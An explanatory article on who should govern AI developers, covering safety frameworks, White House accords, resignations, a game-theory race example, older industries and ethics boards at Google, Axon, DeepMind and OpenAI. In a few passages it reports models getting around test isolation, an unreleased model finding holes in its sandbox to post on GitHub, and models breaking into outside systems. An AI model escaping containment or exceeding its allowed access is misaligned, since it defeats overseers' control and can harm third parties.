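# Who should govern AI developers: company self-regulation, government regulation, and the disputes over ethics boards and resignations

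## Who can restrain an AI developer, and how

An AI developer is a company that builds artificial intelligence models, the trained programs behind chatbots, coding assistants, face recognition and a growing amount of military software. The best-known developers of the most capable models are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Since the mid-2010s, such companies have tried to limit what they build and sell through ethics boards, internal review teams, unusual corporate structures and published safety promises. Some of their employees came to think these limits were too weak, and protested, resigned or asked governments to step in. Others would rather leave the decisions to the companies, and some people distrust both companies and governments.

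Under self-regulation, a company or industry writes, applies and can change its own rules, while under government regulation a legislature or public agency sets rules backed by legal penalties. *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015), a study by the OECD's consumer-policy committee, uses "self-regulation" only for groups of firms that agree on common rules, but writers on AI usually apply the term to a single company's policy too. The study places co-regulation, in which industry and government share the work, on a continuum between self-regulation and government regulation. *Designing Self- and Co-Regulation Initiatives* (McEntaggart, Etienne and Uddin, 2019), a literature review for the British government, borrows a scale that ranks schemes by the strength of their legal backing. At the weak end, the state gives little open support. Further up, a public authority endorses a scheme or a parliament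 gives it statutory powers, and at the strong end a regulator and industry run a statutory regime together.

### From a company policy to a statute

What mostly changes along this range is who can drop a rule once it becomes inconvenient.

A company can restrain itself through its own policy. The main example is the safety framework, a published document in which a developer sets out which dangers it tests its models for and what it will do if a model reaches a danger threshold. Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic can revise this policy itself, and weakened it in February 2026 under competitive pressure, as Voss (2026) reported in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines*. Companies sometimes hold back without a law requiring it. According to NDTV, OpenAI slowed some development work in the summer of 2026 after its models got around the controls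 meant to isolate them during a test and reached another company's systems.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law obliges a company to keep. AI developers made such promises at the White House in July 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Outsiders can at least check them, as *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) did for the White House list. But according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), the developers define the risks, choose the tests, report on themselves and revise the promises alone. The same paper graded several systems of AI oversight on six dimensions. Voluntary commitments failed on four, while the US Food and Drug Administration's oversight of medical AI failed on none. These grades are the researchers' judgements, and the FDA is a demanding comparison because it is an old regulator with legal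 powers.

The newest promise is a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which six companies signed in September 2026 (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, though elsewhere the term means AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. In December the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House had meanwhile been weighing whether to give the accord legal force.

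An industry body sets common rules or practices for its members, and the leading AI developers have one, the Frontier Model Forum. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models while they are running, uses the forum as one of its reference cases of self-regulation, where enforcement depends on reputation, contracts and pressure between companies. Three of the survey's technical checks cannot work under self-regulation, because each needs a trusted outsider to certify the result. An industry body might get around this by setting up independent auditors.

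The OECD committee drew on 23 case studies, from advertising to toys, and concluded that industry self-regulation works better with few firms, shared interests and real penalties. It left out areas where self-regulation had not worked, so the cases don't show how often it fails. AI has few leading firms, which helps, but American developers worry about falling behind Chinese competitors if they slow down. The Irish Times reported in September 2026 that they also fear antitrust trouble if they agree among themselves to pause.

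A government can also have an agency back up an industry body's rules. In some countries a financial firm must join its industry's scheme to get an operating licence, and can lose the licence for breaking the scheme's rules. One proposal for AI, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), would instead use private regulators that are independent of the industry. A government commission would license and audit these regulators and decide whether to renew their licences. Developers that chose to join one would be protected from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing their models, but would lose that protection if they broke the rules.

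A statute binds companies whether they agree or not. The usual example is the European Union's AI Act, which stands out because the United States and Canada, among others, have relied on voluntary promises. Statutes are still vulnerable to industry influence. McEntaggart and colleagues point out that regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees, has a long record in financial regulation.

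Voluntary industry standards can become mandatory. American toy-makers wrote a safety standard in 1976, and in 2012 a federal agency made its successor mandatory. The prospect of government rules can also be enough to make an industry change its own. In 2010 the US Federal Communications Commission proposed a rule against surprise charges on phone bills, the wireless industry revised its own code, and the commission put its proposal on hold while reserving the right to act. Scholars call this the "shadow of authority". McEntaggart and colleagues found support for this effect in a review of about 100 sources, only one of which was an experiment. They also found signs that steady monitoring without an open threat may improve conduct more.

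### Who can act on a company

Directors hold ultimate responsibility for a company and appoint its chief executive. Managers write its policies and decide which reviews a product must pass. Shareholders can vote on resolutions, replace the directors, sell their shares or sue. *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (Cihon, Schuett and Baum, 2021) describes shareholders' power as extensive in principle but often limited in practice. Resolutions are generally only advisory. Activist investors across all industries ran 205 campaigns in 2019 and won 76 board seats. The founders of Alphabet, Google's parent company, hold a majority of the votes without owning a majority of the shares, and Facebook has a similar structure. Amazon shareholders put forward resolutions in 2019 and 2020 on the company's sales of face recognition to government agencies. Amazon tried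 to block the vote and the US securities regulator stopped it, but both resolutions failed.

Staff make many design decisions that managers never see. They can also pressure managers by raising objections in meetings, leaking, signing letters, walking out or resigning, though managers can fire them for it. Customers can refuse to buy or insist on terms, but a big customer may want fewer limits. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in early 2026 for refusing to allow its technology to be used in autonomous weapons. Competitors also have some influence on one another. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling face recognition to police one after another in 2020.

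Public agencies can investigate, license and fine, but only as far as statutes allow. Courts act when somebody sues. Liability compensates victims and gives producers a reason to avoid further harm. Courts can also restrain the government. In August 2026, a federal judge ruled the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic unlawful. Only legislators can create new duties for a whole industry, or an agency to enforce them. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, called for an AI agency in September 2026. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, doubts that states will use this power fully, because governments have reason to rely on AI companies for national strength.

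These actors achieve more when several act together. Cihon, Schuett and Baum describe a pattern at Google in which workers apparently leaked information about a controversial project, the press reported it, thousands of employees signed a letter, and management backed down. This happened in 2018 with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for classifying drone video, and again with a censored search engine for China. Letters alone did not persuade management at Microsoft or Amazon that year.

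AI staff have more leverage over their employers than staff in most industries because few people can do the work. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) reported estimates of the talent pool that ranged from 22,400 to 300,000 people, and pay of $300,000 to $500,000 a year for specialists with little or no industry experience. An AI company could not easily replace these workers or operate with only a few of them. In a small British survey, 16% of people in AI had left a company over products they thought harmful, compared with 5% of all technology workers. Staff also work with a model before anyone outside has seen it, so they may know about risks that a regulator does not. When the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026, calling the race to build more powerful AI a gamble with people's lives, key colleagues who remained there publicly endorsed the warning (Nolan,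 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

Belfield also saw weaknesses in AI workers' position: hardly any unions, secrecy agreements that still applied after people left, and a growing supply of graduates. By 2025, Reis saw some evidence that staff were resisting military work less than before. However, in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking for ways to manage the pace of AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic also backed the statement, so signing was much safer for their staff than protesting.

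### Two kinds of concern

Some people in these disputes worry about present uses of AI, such as weapons, surveillance, discrimination, and advertising based on what users confide to a chatbot. Others worry about loss of control, meaning that future systems could become so capable and independent that people can no longer direct or stop them. Research on present harms is mostly called AI ethics, and research on loss of control and other catastrophes is mostly called AI safety. Within one week in February 2026, one person resigned over each concern. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its advertising plans, and Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic's head of safeguards research, left with a letter declaring that "the world is in peril", according to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*.

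People who hold one of these concerns often do not share the other. Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google in 2020 after the company asked her to withdraw a research paper. *Google's ouster of a top A.I. researcher* (Kahn, 2020) examines the case. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, left Google in 2023 to warn about AI taking over. When a CNN interviewer asked him about Gebru shortly afterwards, he replied that her and her colleagues' concerns "aren't as existentially serious" (West Hawaii Today, 2023). Meredith Whittaker, another former Google employee, told Fast Company that the earliest and most concrete warnings had generally come from women, particularly Black women and women of colour, and that people found them easy to ignore.

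Gebru was still critical in a 2026 interview with Democracy Now!, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight*, where she called claims of existential risk overblown and accused AI executives of lobbying for self-regulation to escape liability under existing laws. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, sees a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Ghaffary (2026) reported in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*. He does not think the industry is on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. Both find the companies' own efforts inadequate, but for very different reasons.

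Research is also split between AI safety and AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship at twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. They trace the divide partly to the "distraction argument", the claim that talk of distant catastrophe draws money and attention away from people whom AI already harms, and partly to engineers' complaint that calls for justice are hard to turn into changes to a model. However, 51% of authors with at least two papers had used the vocabulary of both fields, so the two groups are less separate than the collaboration figure suggests.

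Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to classify about 3,500 papers on AI safety and AI ethics and found that 95.4% did not engage with the other field. This figure reflects a lack of engagement more than hostility, since it includes papers such as one on biased hiring software that never mentions runaway AI. Only 32 papers were classified as outright confrontation.

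The divide between safety and ethics affects which harms a given restraint can address. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), the definition of safety that dominates developers' safety frameworks covers misaligned models, misuse, loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction, while discrimination and privacy fall under ethics. A developer could therefore follow its framework fully and still sell a system that treats people unfairly. Likewise, a law against unfair hiring software would do nothing about a model that escapes its test environment.

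### Timeline, 2014 to 2026

| Date | Event | Means of restraint |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | Google buys DeepMind and agrees to an ethics board | Ethics board |
| June 2018 | Google gives up Project Maven | Staff protest |
| April 2019 | Google dissolves its outside AI council days after launch | Ethics board |
| December 2020 | Google and Timnit Gebru part over a paper | Internal review |
| July 2023 | Seven companies make promises at the White House | Voluntary commitment |
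| November 2023 | OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman, who returns within days | Directors |
| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike leave OpenAI | Resignation |
| October 2025 | OpenAI's business becomes a public benefit corporation | Corporate structure |
| February 2026 | Anthropic weakens its scaling policy | Safety framework |
| July 2026 | Over 1,100 AI staff back a call to manage the pace | Joint statement |
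| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon quits Anthropic | Resignation |
| September 2026 | Six companies sign the White House accord | Voluntary commitment |
| December 2026 | Signatories accept deadlines for auditors and controls | Voluntary commitment |

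## The arguments for company control and for government control

The usual argument for leaving AI companies in charge is that they have the expertise. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made this argument on the NBC programme *Meet the Press* in May 2023. He thought that only people in the industry knew what the technology could do and that outsiders who wrote rules early would write restrictive ones, so the companies should set the limits themselves. "There's no one in the government who could get it right," he said, according to Futurism. Hetzner (2023), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation*, reported that Schmidt hoped for an agreement among the main companies to avoid a "race to the bottom", in which each one cuts safety to keep up with the others.

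Governments can hire experts, though. The US Commerce Department has a testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and its recent history partly supports Schmidt. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the office's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after about three months. The Trump administration had already replaced its original choice for the job, Colin Burns, because he once worked for Anthropic. Many of the people who understand the newest models have worked for a company that makes them, so a government that refuses to hire such people will lack expertise. But that refusal is a political choice that another administration could reverse.

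Schmidt's argument also relies too heavily on expertise. An engineer can estimate how likely a model is to help somebody build a weapon, but that estimate doesn't determine how much of the risk the public should accept. Schmidt has come close to conceding this. In the GZERO Media interview *We have to control AI before it controls us*, he recalled that physicists worked out nuclear deterrence in the 1950s together with historians, economists and social scientists, and he wanted the same mix of people for AI.

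A better argument for company control is that companies can act faster than legislatures. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had spent an hour finding holes in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, so that it could post a result on GitHub. OpenAI paused the model's deployment and built new safeguards, Kahn reported. No parliament could have reacted to a fault that only OpenAI's staff had seen. However, a company can drop a restriction as quickly as it adopts one, as Anthropic did when it weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy. Governments sometimes act quickly too. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Washington intervened twice within about five weeks that summer to restrict or delay access to new models, first Anthropic's and then OpenAI's. It described the interventions as improvised, which is roughly what Schmidt had feared.

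### Rules that protect big companies

Other opponents of early rules worry that the rules would favor large companies, which can absorb the cost of complying more easily than a start-up or a group of volunteers can. These opponents argue that large companies know this and will lobby for rules in the name of safety, so early regulation will leave a few firms in control of AI.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who invests in AI, made this argument in June 2023 by comparing AI regulation to Prohibition. Devout Baptists supported the American ban on alcohol because they thought drink was ruining the country, while bootleggers supported it because they would profit from illegal sales (Fortune, 2023). Andreessen sees the big AI companies as the bootleggers. He wrote that they wanted a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" safe from start-ups and open-source competitors, according to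 Fudzilla (2023). Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, went further and opposed any regulation of AI. He credited the internet's "golden age of innovation" to a lack of rules and wanted AI decentralised and open source, Newsio (2023) reported. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture, according to Futurism.

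The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it to their own benefit, an idea known as regulatory capture. A rule may be worth millions to each of a few firms while costing each member of the public very little, so the firms have far more reason to lobby. Regulators also depend on those firms for information and may hope to work for them later. A captured agency can write rules so strict that newcomers cannot meet them, or so lax that established firms barely notice them. Andreessen and LeCun fear strict rules, while people who want governments in charge mostly fear lax ones. Lighter duties for small developers would help with excessive strictness but would do nothing about an inspector who goes easy on the largest companies.

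The usual reply to Andreessen is that rules can spare small developers. According to Axios, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were all asking for some outside control by July 2026, but only over the few most powerful models. The reply became weaker that month, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that performs close to the best American ones. Anyone can download the numbers that determine an open-weight model's behaviour and run or change the model. A rule that applies only to the most powerful models would now cover open ones as well.

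Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a safety reason for treating open models differently. Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer withdraw access, update the safeguards or stop misuse, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) summarised his view. His company would still gain from tighter rules on open models, and David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned that such rules could amount to regulatory capture. But a rule that helps an incumbent can still be a good one. Many of the accusers also have interests at stake. Andreessen's firm backs start-ups, and LeCun's employer was giving away open models when he made his accusation.

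So the argument depends mostly on how dangerous the models are. In a 2026 speech at the United Nations, transcribed in Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026), LeCun called warnings about cyberattacks and bioweapons widely overstated and compared limits on access to limits on the printing press. He also said that today's language models can invent things only in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check whether the result works. But that exception covers cyberattacks, because breaking into a computer system is largely a coding problem and an attacker can check whether the attack worked.

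### Risks to people outside the company

The argument for government control is that a company can profit from releasing a dangerous model while much of the damage falls on people who never dealt with the company, such as patients at a hospital that criminals attack with the model's help. A company that considers only its own gains and losses will take more risk than is good for everybody. A government can make it take harm to others into account through fines, required tests or a ban.

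Defenders of self-regulation reply that companies already face consequences for harm through lawsuits and lost reputation. Lawsuits work for ordinary harms, but no company can pay out more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit deters less when the possible damage is greatest. Reputation is also an imperfect deterrent because one firm's scandal often hurts the whole industry, as Lenox (2004) explained in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*. This gives firms a reason to agree on common standards, but also a reason to leave the effort to others. The worst firms have a reason to join so that they look respectable.

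Another argument is that companies abandon promises that cost them too much revenue. In remarks that MIT Sloan published, Schmidt himself asked how anyone would get chief executives who are "driven by revenue" to agree on anything. That is a serious problem for the agreement he proposed on television. According to Kahn, Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of AI, sees the practical case for starting with voluntary rules but wants a clear plan for making them mandatory.

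Governments also yield to competitive pressure. According to Axios, the Trump administration has publicly resisted an equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration for AI because it fears falling behind China. But a law can impose the same cost on competing companies, whereas a company that keeps a voluntary promise may lose business to one that doesn't.

The argument from legitimacy applies even to careful companies. Some of the people building advanced AI think it could cause a catastrophe, and those who would suffer did not choose the companies' executives and cannot vote them out. People should have some influence over decisions that put their lives at risk, so a private company should not make those decisions alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepts at least part of this argument. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), he wants the government, not any one company,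 to hold the power to slow AI development, so that the decision goes through a democratic process. At the White House that week, he mainly discussed OpenAI's most powerful model yet.

This argument also has limits. An elected government answers only to its own citizens, while an American model could harm people anywhere. Kahn points out that a state could also build a dangerous model for its army, outside any rules on commercial products. And accountability does not guarantee good judgement, since voters might accept a risk that a cautious company would refuse.

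### A race between two labs

A simple game can show why a promise might fail even when both companies would prefer to keep it. Suppose two labs each have a new model and must choose between waiting for more safety tests and releasing it now. The invented numbers show how good each outcome is for each lab, with Lab A's first.

| | Lab B waits | Lab B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A waits** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
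| **Lab A releases** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Lab B waits, Lab A gets 3 by waiting and 5 by releasing. If Lab B releases, Lab A gets 0 by waiting and 1 by releasing. Whatever Lab B does, Lab A does better by releasing, and the same holds for Lab B. Both release and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by waiting. A promise to wait doesn't change these payoffs, so each lab would still do better by releasing.

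Now suppose a regulator penalizes any lab that releases early. If the other lab waits, releasing is worth 5 minus the penalty, so waiting is better once the penalty exceeds 2. If the other lab releases, waiting is better once the penalty exceeds 1. Any penalty above 2 therefore makes waiting better for each lab whatever the other does, and each ends up with 3. A penalty between 1 and 2 would stop only one lab, since each would still want to release if it expected the other to wait.

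Supporters of self-regulation can reply that companies compete more than once. Suppose each lab keeps its promise to wait unless the other breaks it, and then releases early in every later round. A lab that breaks the promise gains 2 once and loses 2 in each later round. If there is always a better than even chance of another round, a lab does better by keeping the promise, even without a regulator. This argument is reasonable for companies that expect to compete for decades, but it fails if a lab thinks the winner of the current round will be too far ahead for anyone to catch.

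Foreign rivals change the result more. Suppose the penalty is 3 but Lab B is in a country that does not impose it. Lab B will release and get 5, while Lab A will wait and get 0. Lab A's government will soon hear complaints that its rule is giving the market to a foreign company. If the regulator catches only one early release in four, the penalty has to be above 8 to have the same effect. Labs can also use a powerful model internally without releasing it, which is harder for outsiders to detect.

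The table is also based on the assumption that waiting is right. It counts only the effects on the labs, but the public may also gain or lose from an early release. If each early release were worth more than 2 to the public, because it helped doctors or let programmers fix security holes, two early releases would do more good in total than two delays. The regulator's penalty would then push every company into the same mistake.

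### Distrust of companies and governments

Some people accept the criticisms of both sides and argue that as many people as possible should have access to the strongest models, because anyone with sole control of them could abuse it. In their view, companies chase revenue, and regulators can come to serve the companies. They also consider governments dangerous users of AI, since governments run armies and police forces and can punish a supplier that refuses them, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic.

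Mark Zuckerberg of Meta made this case in July 2026, presenting widely available "personal superintelligence" as protection against control by a handful of companies and governments, according to Axios. People increasingly get their information through AI assistants, and LeCun told the UN that democracy and cultural diversity will suffer if a few American and Chinese companies own all the assistants. He has helped start Project Tapestry, in which partners in different countries would train a shared open model without handing over their data. When the US government restricted Anthropic's most advanced models, he called the ban a tool of power, TechCentral.ie reported.

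This remedy also gives attackers access. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, argues that open models give defenders better tools, and there is some evidence for that. Kahn's newsletter linked to a report that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had used a Chinese model to fight off an automated cyberattack because the safeguards on American models got in the way. Yet in the same summer, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems during security tests. Those companies could restrict their models afterwards, but nobody could have recalled an open one. Somebody also still has to make rules when access is wide, and Zuckerberg's version still relies on a very large company to build the models.

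A more modest answer is to keep both company and government control and have each check the other. *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, sets out one form of this. A regulator begins with persuasion and lets firms write many of their own rules. If a firm does not cooperate, the regulator moves to warnings, then fines, and finally takes away the firm's licence. Persuasion should settle most cases because firms know the harsher penalties are available. To guard against regulatory capture, the book also proposes giving a public-interest group the same information as the regulator, a seat in the negotiations and the power to take firms to court.

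This approach suits AI breaches that are frequent and fairly small, such as poor documentation or skipped tests, but works badly where one release could cause irreversible harm, because regulators would have no chance to escalate. It also needs a credible final sanction. The European Union can impose fines under its AI Act, but the United States has no licence for AI developers that it could revoke, and companies cannot predict restrictions that officials improvise for one model at a time.

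### Evidence from older industries

The chemical industry provides the best-known test of self-regulation without penalties. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the main American trade association responded by requiring all its members to adopt a programme called Responsible Care. Its codes listed more than 100 management practices, such as continually reducing waste, but each company chose its own targets and graded its own progress. When researchers examined the programme, the association had not expelled any company for poor performance.

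King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), checked the results against government data. They studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, and weighted the emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity. They then compared each facility's emissions with what its size and type of product would predict. Members were dirtier than comparable firms when the programme began. Afterwards they improved no faster than non-members, and in some of the statistical models they improved more slowly. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so members did get cleaner, but the programme does not seem to have been the reason.

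Members did no better than non-members in every test, but it is less certain that they improved more slowly. The slower improvement disappeared when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, though that test was weak because few firms joined or left. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly at the start. King and Lenox think some firms joined for the cover that membership gave them, a weakness in the programme that Cunningham (1994) had already identified in *Policing Pollution*.

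The industry later replaced the old codes and added a security programme with outside checks, as the Duke Chronicle (2002) reported. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credited the research with a direct role in the reform. So outside measurement seems to have helped a weak scheme improve.

The safety frameworks of AI developers resemble early Responsible Care, since each company picks its own danger thresholds and largely judges whether it has reached them. But King and Lenox could do their study only because American law had required factories to report toxic emissions since 1987. No comparable public record exists for AI, so researchers would have little data for testing whether companies with safety frameworks cause less harm.

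Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had promised to find and correct their own violations. Facilities were more likely to keep that promise when regulators heavily inspected them and their competitors, and when they had made it without being explicitly threatened. Facilities with a poor record were much less likely to keep it. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

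Like the review by McEntaggart and colleagues, these results favour steady monitoring over open threats. But those facilities had a settled law to comply with and inspectors who knew what a violation looked like. AI has few agreed measurements of whether a model is safe, and a regulator would have to develop them while the models kept changing. The finding that the companies most in need of restraint are the least likely to restrain themselves probably applies to AI more easily, because it doesn't depend on such measurements.

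Supporters of self-regulation often cite nuclear power as a success. American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, and it sends teams that include staff from other companies to evaluate each plant. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged in 1994 that it had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox point out that the industry had few companies and that regulation limited competition between them. The industry also had what Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can shut a plant down. The institute twice passed its own assessments to the commission, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

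Like the nuclear industry, AI has a small number of leading firms, and its developers also suffer when a competitor has an accident. But AI developers have more reason to keep competitors' engineers out. A nuclear utility in those years lost few customers to its neighbour by spending an extra month on repairs, so it risked little by letting the neighbour's engineers look around, whereas an AI developer that delays a model may lose customers within days.

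## Outside ethics boards that only advise

AI developers have reason to keep competitors' engineers out, but they can let in outsiders who don't work for a rival. An advisory ethics board is a panel, usually of academics, lawyers and campaigners, that gives a company opinions it is free to ignore. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) covers the decisions a company makes when it sets one up, most of which affect how easily the company can still do what it wants.

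The company usually appoints the first members, through its directors or a special committee, and the ethics board may choose later members itself. Members get most of their information from the company. Managers decide which projects reach the board and at what stage, and they can leave out awkward facts or bury them in long documents. Members can instead get information from a few trusted employees, but building those relationships takes time they rarely have. Schuett and colleagues found no outside board that seemed to require full-time work. The ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had two official meetings a year and informal contact in between. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year and another $5,000 per meeting.

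Boards generally decide by vote. One that needs a very large majority may never agree on anything, and one that can meet only when the company calls a meeting can't respond to an emergency. The board sends its opinion to the company's managers or directors, and the board's rules determine whether the public sees it too. The company can follow all, some or none of the advice. Members who object can publish their reasons or resign, and hope that staff, customers or shareholders will put pressure on the company.

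### Google's council of 2019

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in March 2019, less than a year after staff protests had led it to give up Project Maven. The council's eight members were to meet four times that year and publish a summary of their discussions. Nearly 2,500 employees signed a petition to remove Kay Coles James over her statements about transgender people and immigrants. James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Critics also objected to a member who ran a drone company. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned in protest at how Google had set the council up. Google cancelled the council about a week after announcing it, before it met.

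The petitioners wanted Google to remove James, arguing that a seat on the council endorsed her views and that biased AI systems were especially likely to harm the people she had spoken against. Google went further and dropped all eight members.

For the same reason, others saw the cancellation as a loss. The council would have given the public a regular account of Google's AI dilemmas from people whose jobs did not depend on Google. A panel without prominent conservatives would also have carried less weight with a Republican government.

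The loss of the council was probably small, though. Four meetings a year is little time to understand even one product, and Google would have decided what the council saw. Google could also have replaced James and kept the other members, so the petition alone doesn't explain why it scrapped the whole council.

### Axon and the Taser drone

Axon's AI Ethics Board, which lasted from 2018 to 2022, left a much fuller record, though Axon is not among the makers of the most capable models. In 2019 the board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough for body cameras. Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, agreed to keep it off them and said that the technology raised "serious ethical concerns", according to Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025). In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), former members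 listed other successes: Axon had withdrawn a tool for collecting data from social media, promoted legislation on licence-plate readers and set up a panel of community leaders. It had also rejected some of the board's advice.

Axon's ethics board spent more than a year considering whether the company should put Tasers on drones, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*. Axon proposed a small pilot in which police would use the drone only where it might let them avoid firing a gun. In spring 2022 the board voted 8–4 against the pilot. Members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also set out the controls a responsible pilot would need and began work on a public report.

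In May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Smith announced that Axon would develop Taser drones for schools and other public places, along with surveillance cameras that could stream live video to police. The board had never considered drones as a response to mass shootings, and for years it had warned Axon against constant live surveillance. The board's operating principles also required Axon to consult it. Barry Friedman, a law professor who had chaired the board, told The Markup that he "begged" Smith not to go public without consulting the board.

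Smith argued in his defence that the public needed to discuss the idea and that police at Uvalde had waited more than an hour to confront the gunman. Friedman replied that there was no need to hurry because Axon would need a couple of years to build anything, as Balsamo (2022) reported in *Company halts plans for Taser drone*. Friedman had the better argument, because a consultation would have only slightly delayed a product that was still years away.

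Nine of the twelve members resigned on 6 June, and Axon paused the project the same day. Only eight had voted against the pilot, so at least one of the nine had been willing to see police test a Taser drone. In a joint statement, they objected to the plan for schools and to Axon's failure to consult them.

Axon kept pursuing the idea. In April 2023 it said that it saw long-term opportunities for robots carrying "less-lethal" weapons, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground vehicles. One of Sky-Hero's devices distracts people with a noise as loud as a semi-automatic rifle. An investor, the Jubitz Family Foundation, asked shareholders to vote against continuing the drone work. Axon answered that drones could have replaced lethal force in 57% of fatal police shootings, but didn't share the analysis behind that figure. By September 2023 Axon still had no armed drone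 for sale. The resignations may have slowed the project, but by Friedman's estimate Axon would not have had a finished product by then anyway.

In September 2022, Axon replaced the board with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which is led by an Axon executive vice president and reviews a limited number of products a year. In 2023, The Markup found no public reports from the new council on Axon's website, and Axon had apparently removed the old board's reports.

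The board's best-known success lasted until December 2025, when police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition. According to Police1, about 50 officers wear the cameras, which compare faces with a list of 6,341 people and a second list of 724 people wanted on serious warrants. The officers aren't told of matches, which the police check for accuracy afterwards. Smith called the trial early field research, not a product launch. In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* (2025), he described the 2019 decision as a pause because the technology "was not ready for responsible use". Better accuracy would be a fair reason to reconsider, but Axon no longer had the board that had asked it to stop. A former chair of the board told the Associated Press he was concerned about the trial, Sentinel Colorado reported.

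### Advisers at DeepMind and OpenAI

DeepMind set up a stronger panel in 2016 for its health business, which was using the records of about 1.6 million patients of a London hospital trust for an app that warned doctors of kidney injury. The nine unpaid reviewers could pay outside experts, commissioned a security audit and published annual reports. Their 2018 report warned that the company could gain excessive monopoly power. However, Britain's data-protection regulator, not the panel, ruled in 2017 that the hospital trust had broken the law in sharing the records. In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the app's team would move to Google, and the panel ended because its reviewers, though they had shown independence, had no say over whether it continued.

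OpenAI introduced eight outside advisers in October 2025, mostly specialists in psychology and mental health, to help make ChatGPT safer for distressed and young users. OpenAI wrote in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) that "we remain responsible for the decisions we make". Hours later, Sam Altman surprised OpenAI's staff by announcing that adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*.

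The council unanimously opposed the feature, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. Its members warned that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would almost certainly get access. At one point, OpenAI's age check was mistaking about 12% of minors for adults. One adviser said that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", citing people who had killed themselves after becoming attached to ChatGPT.

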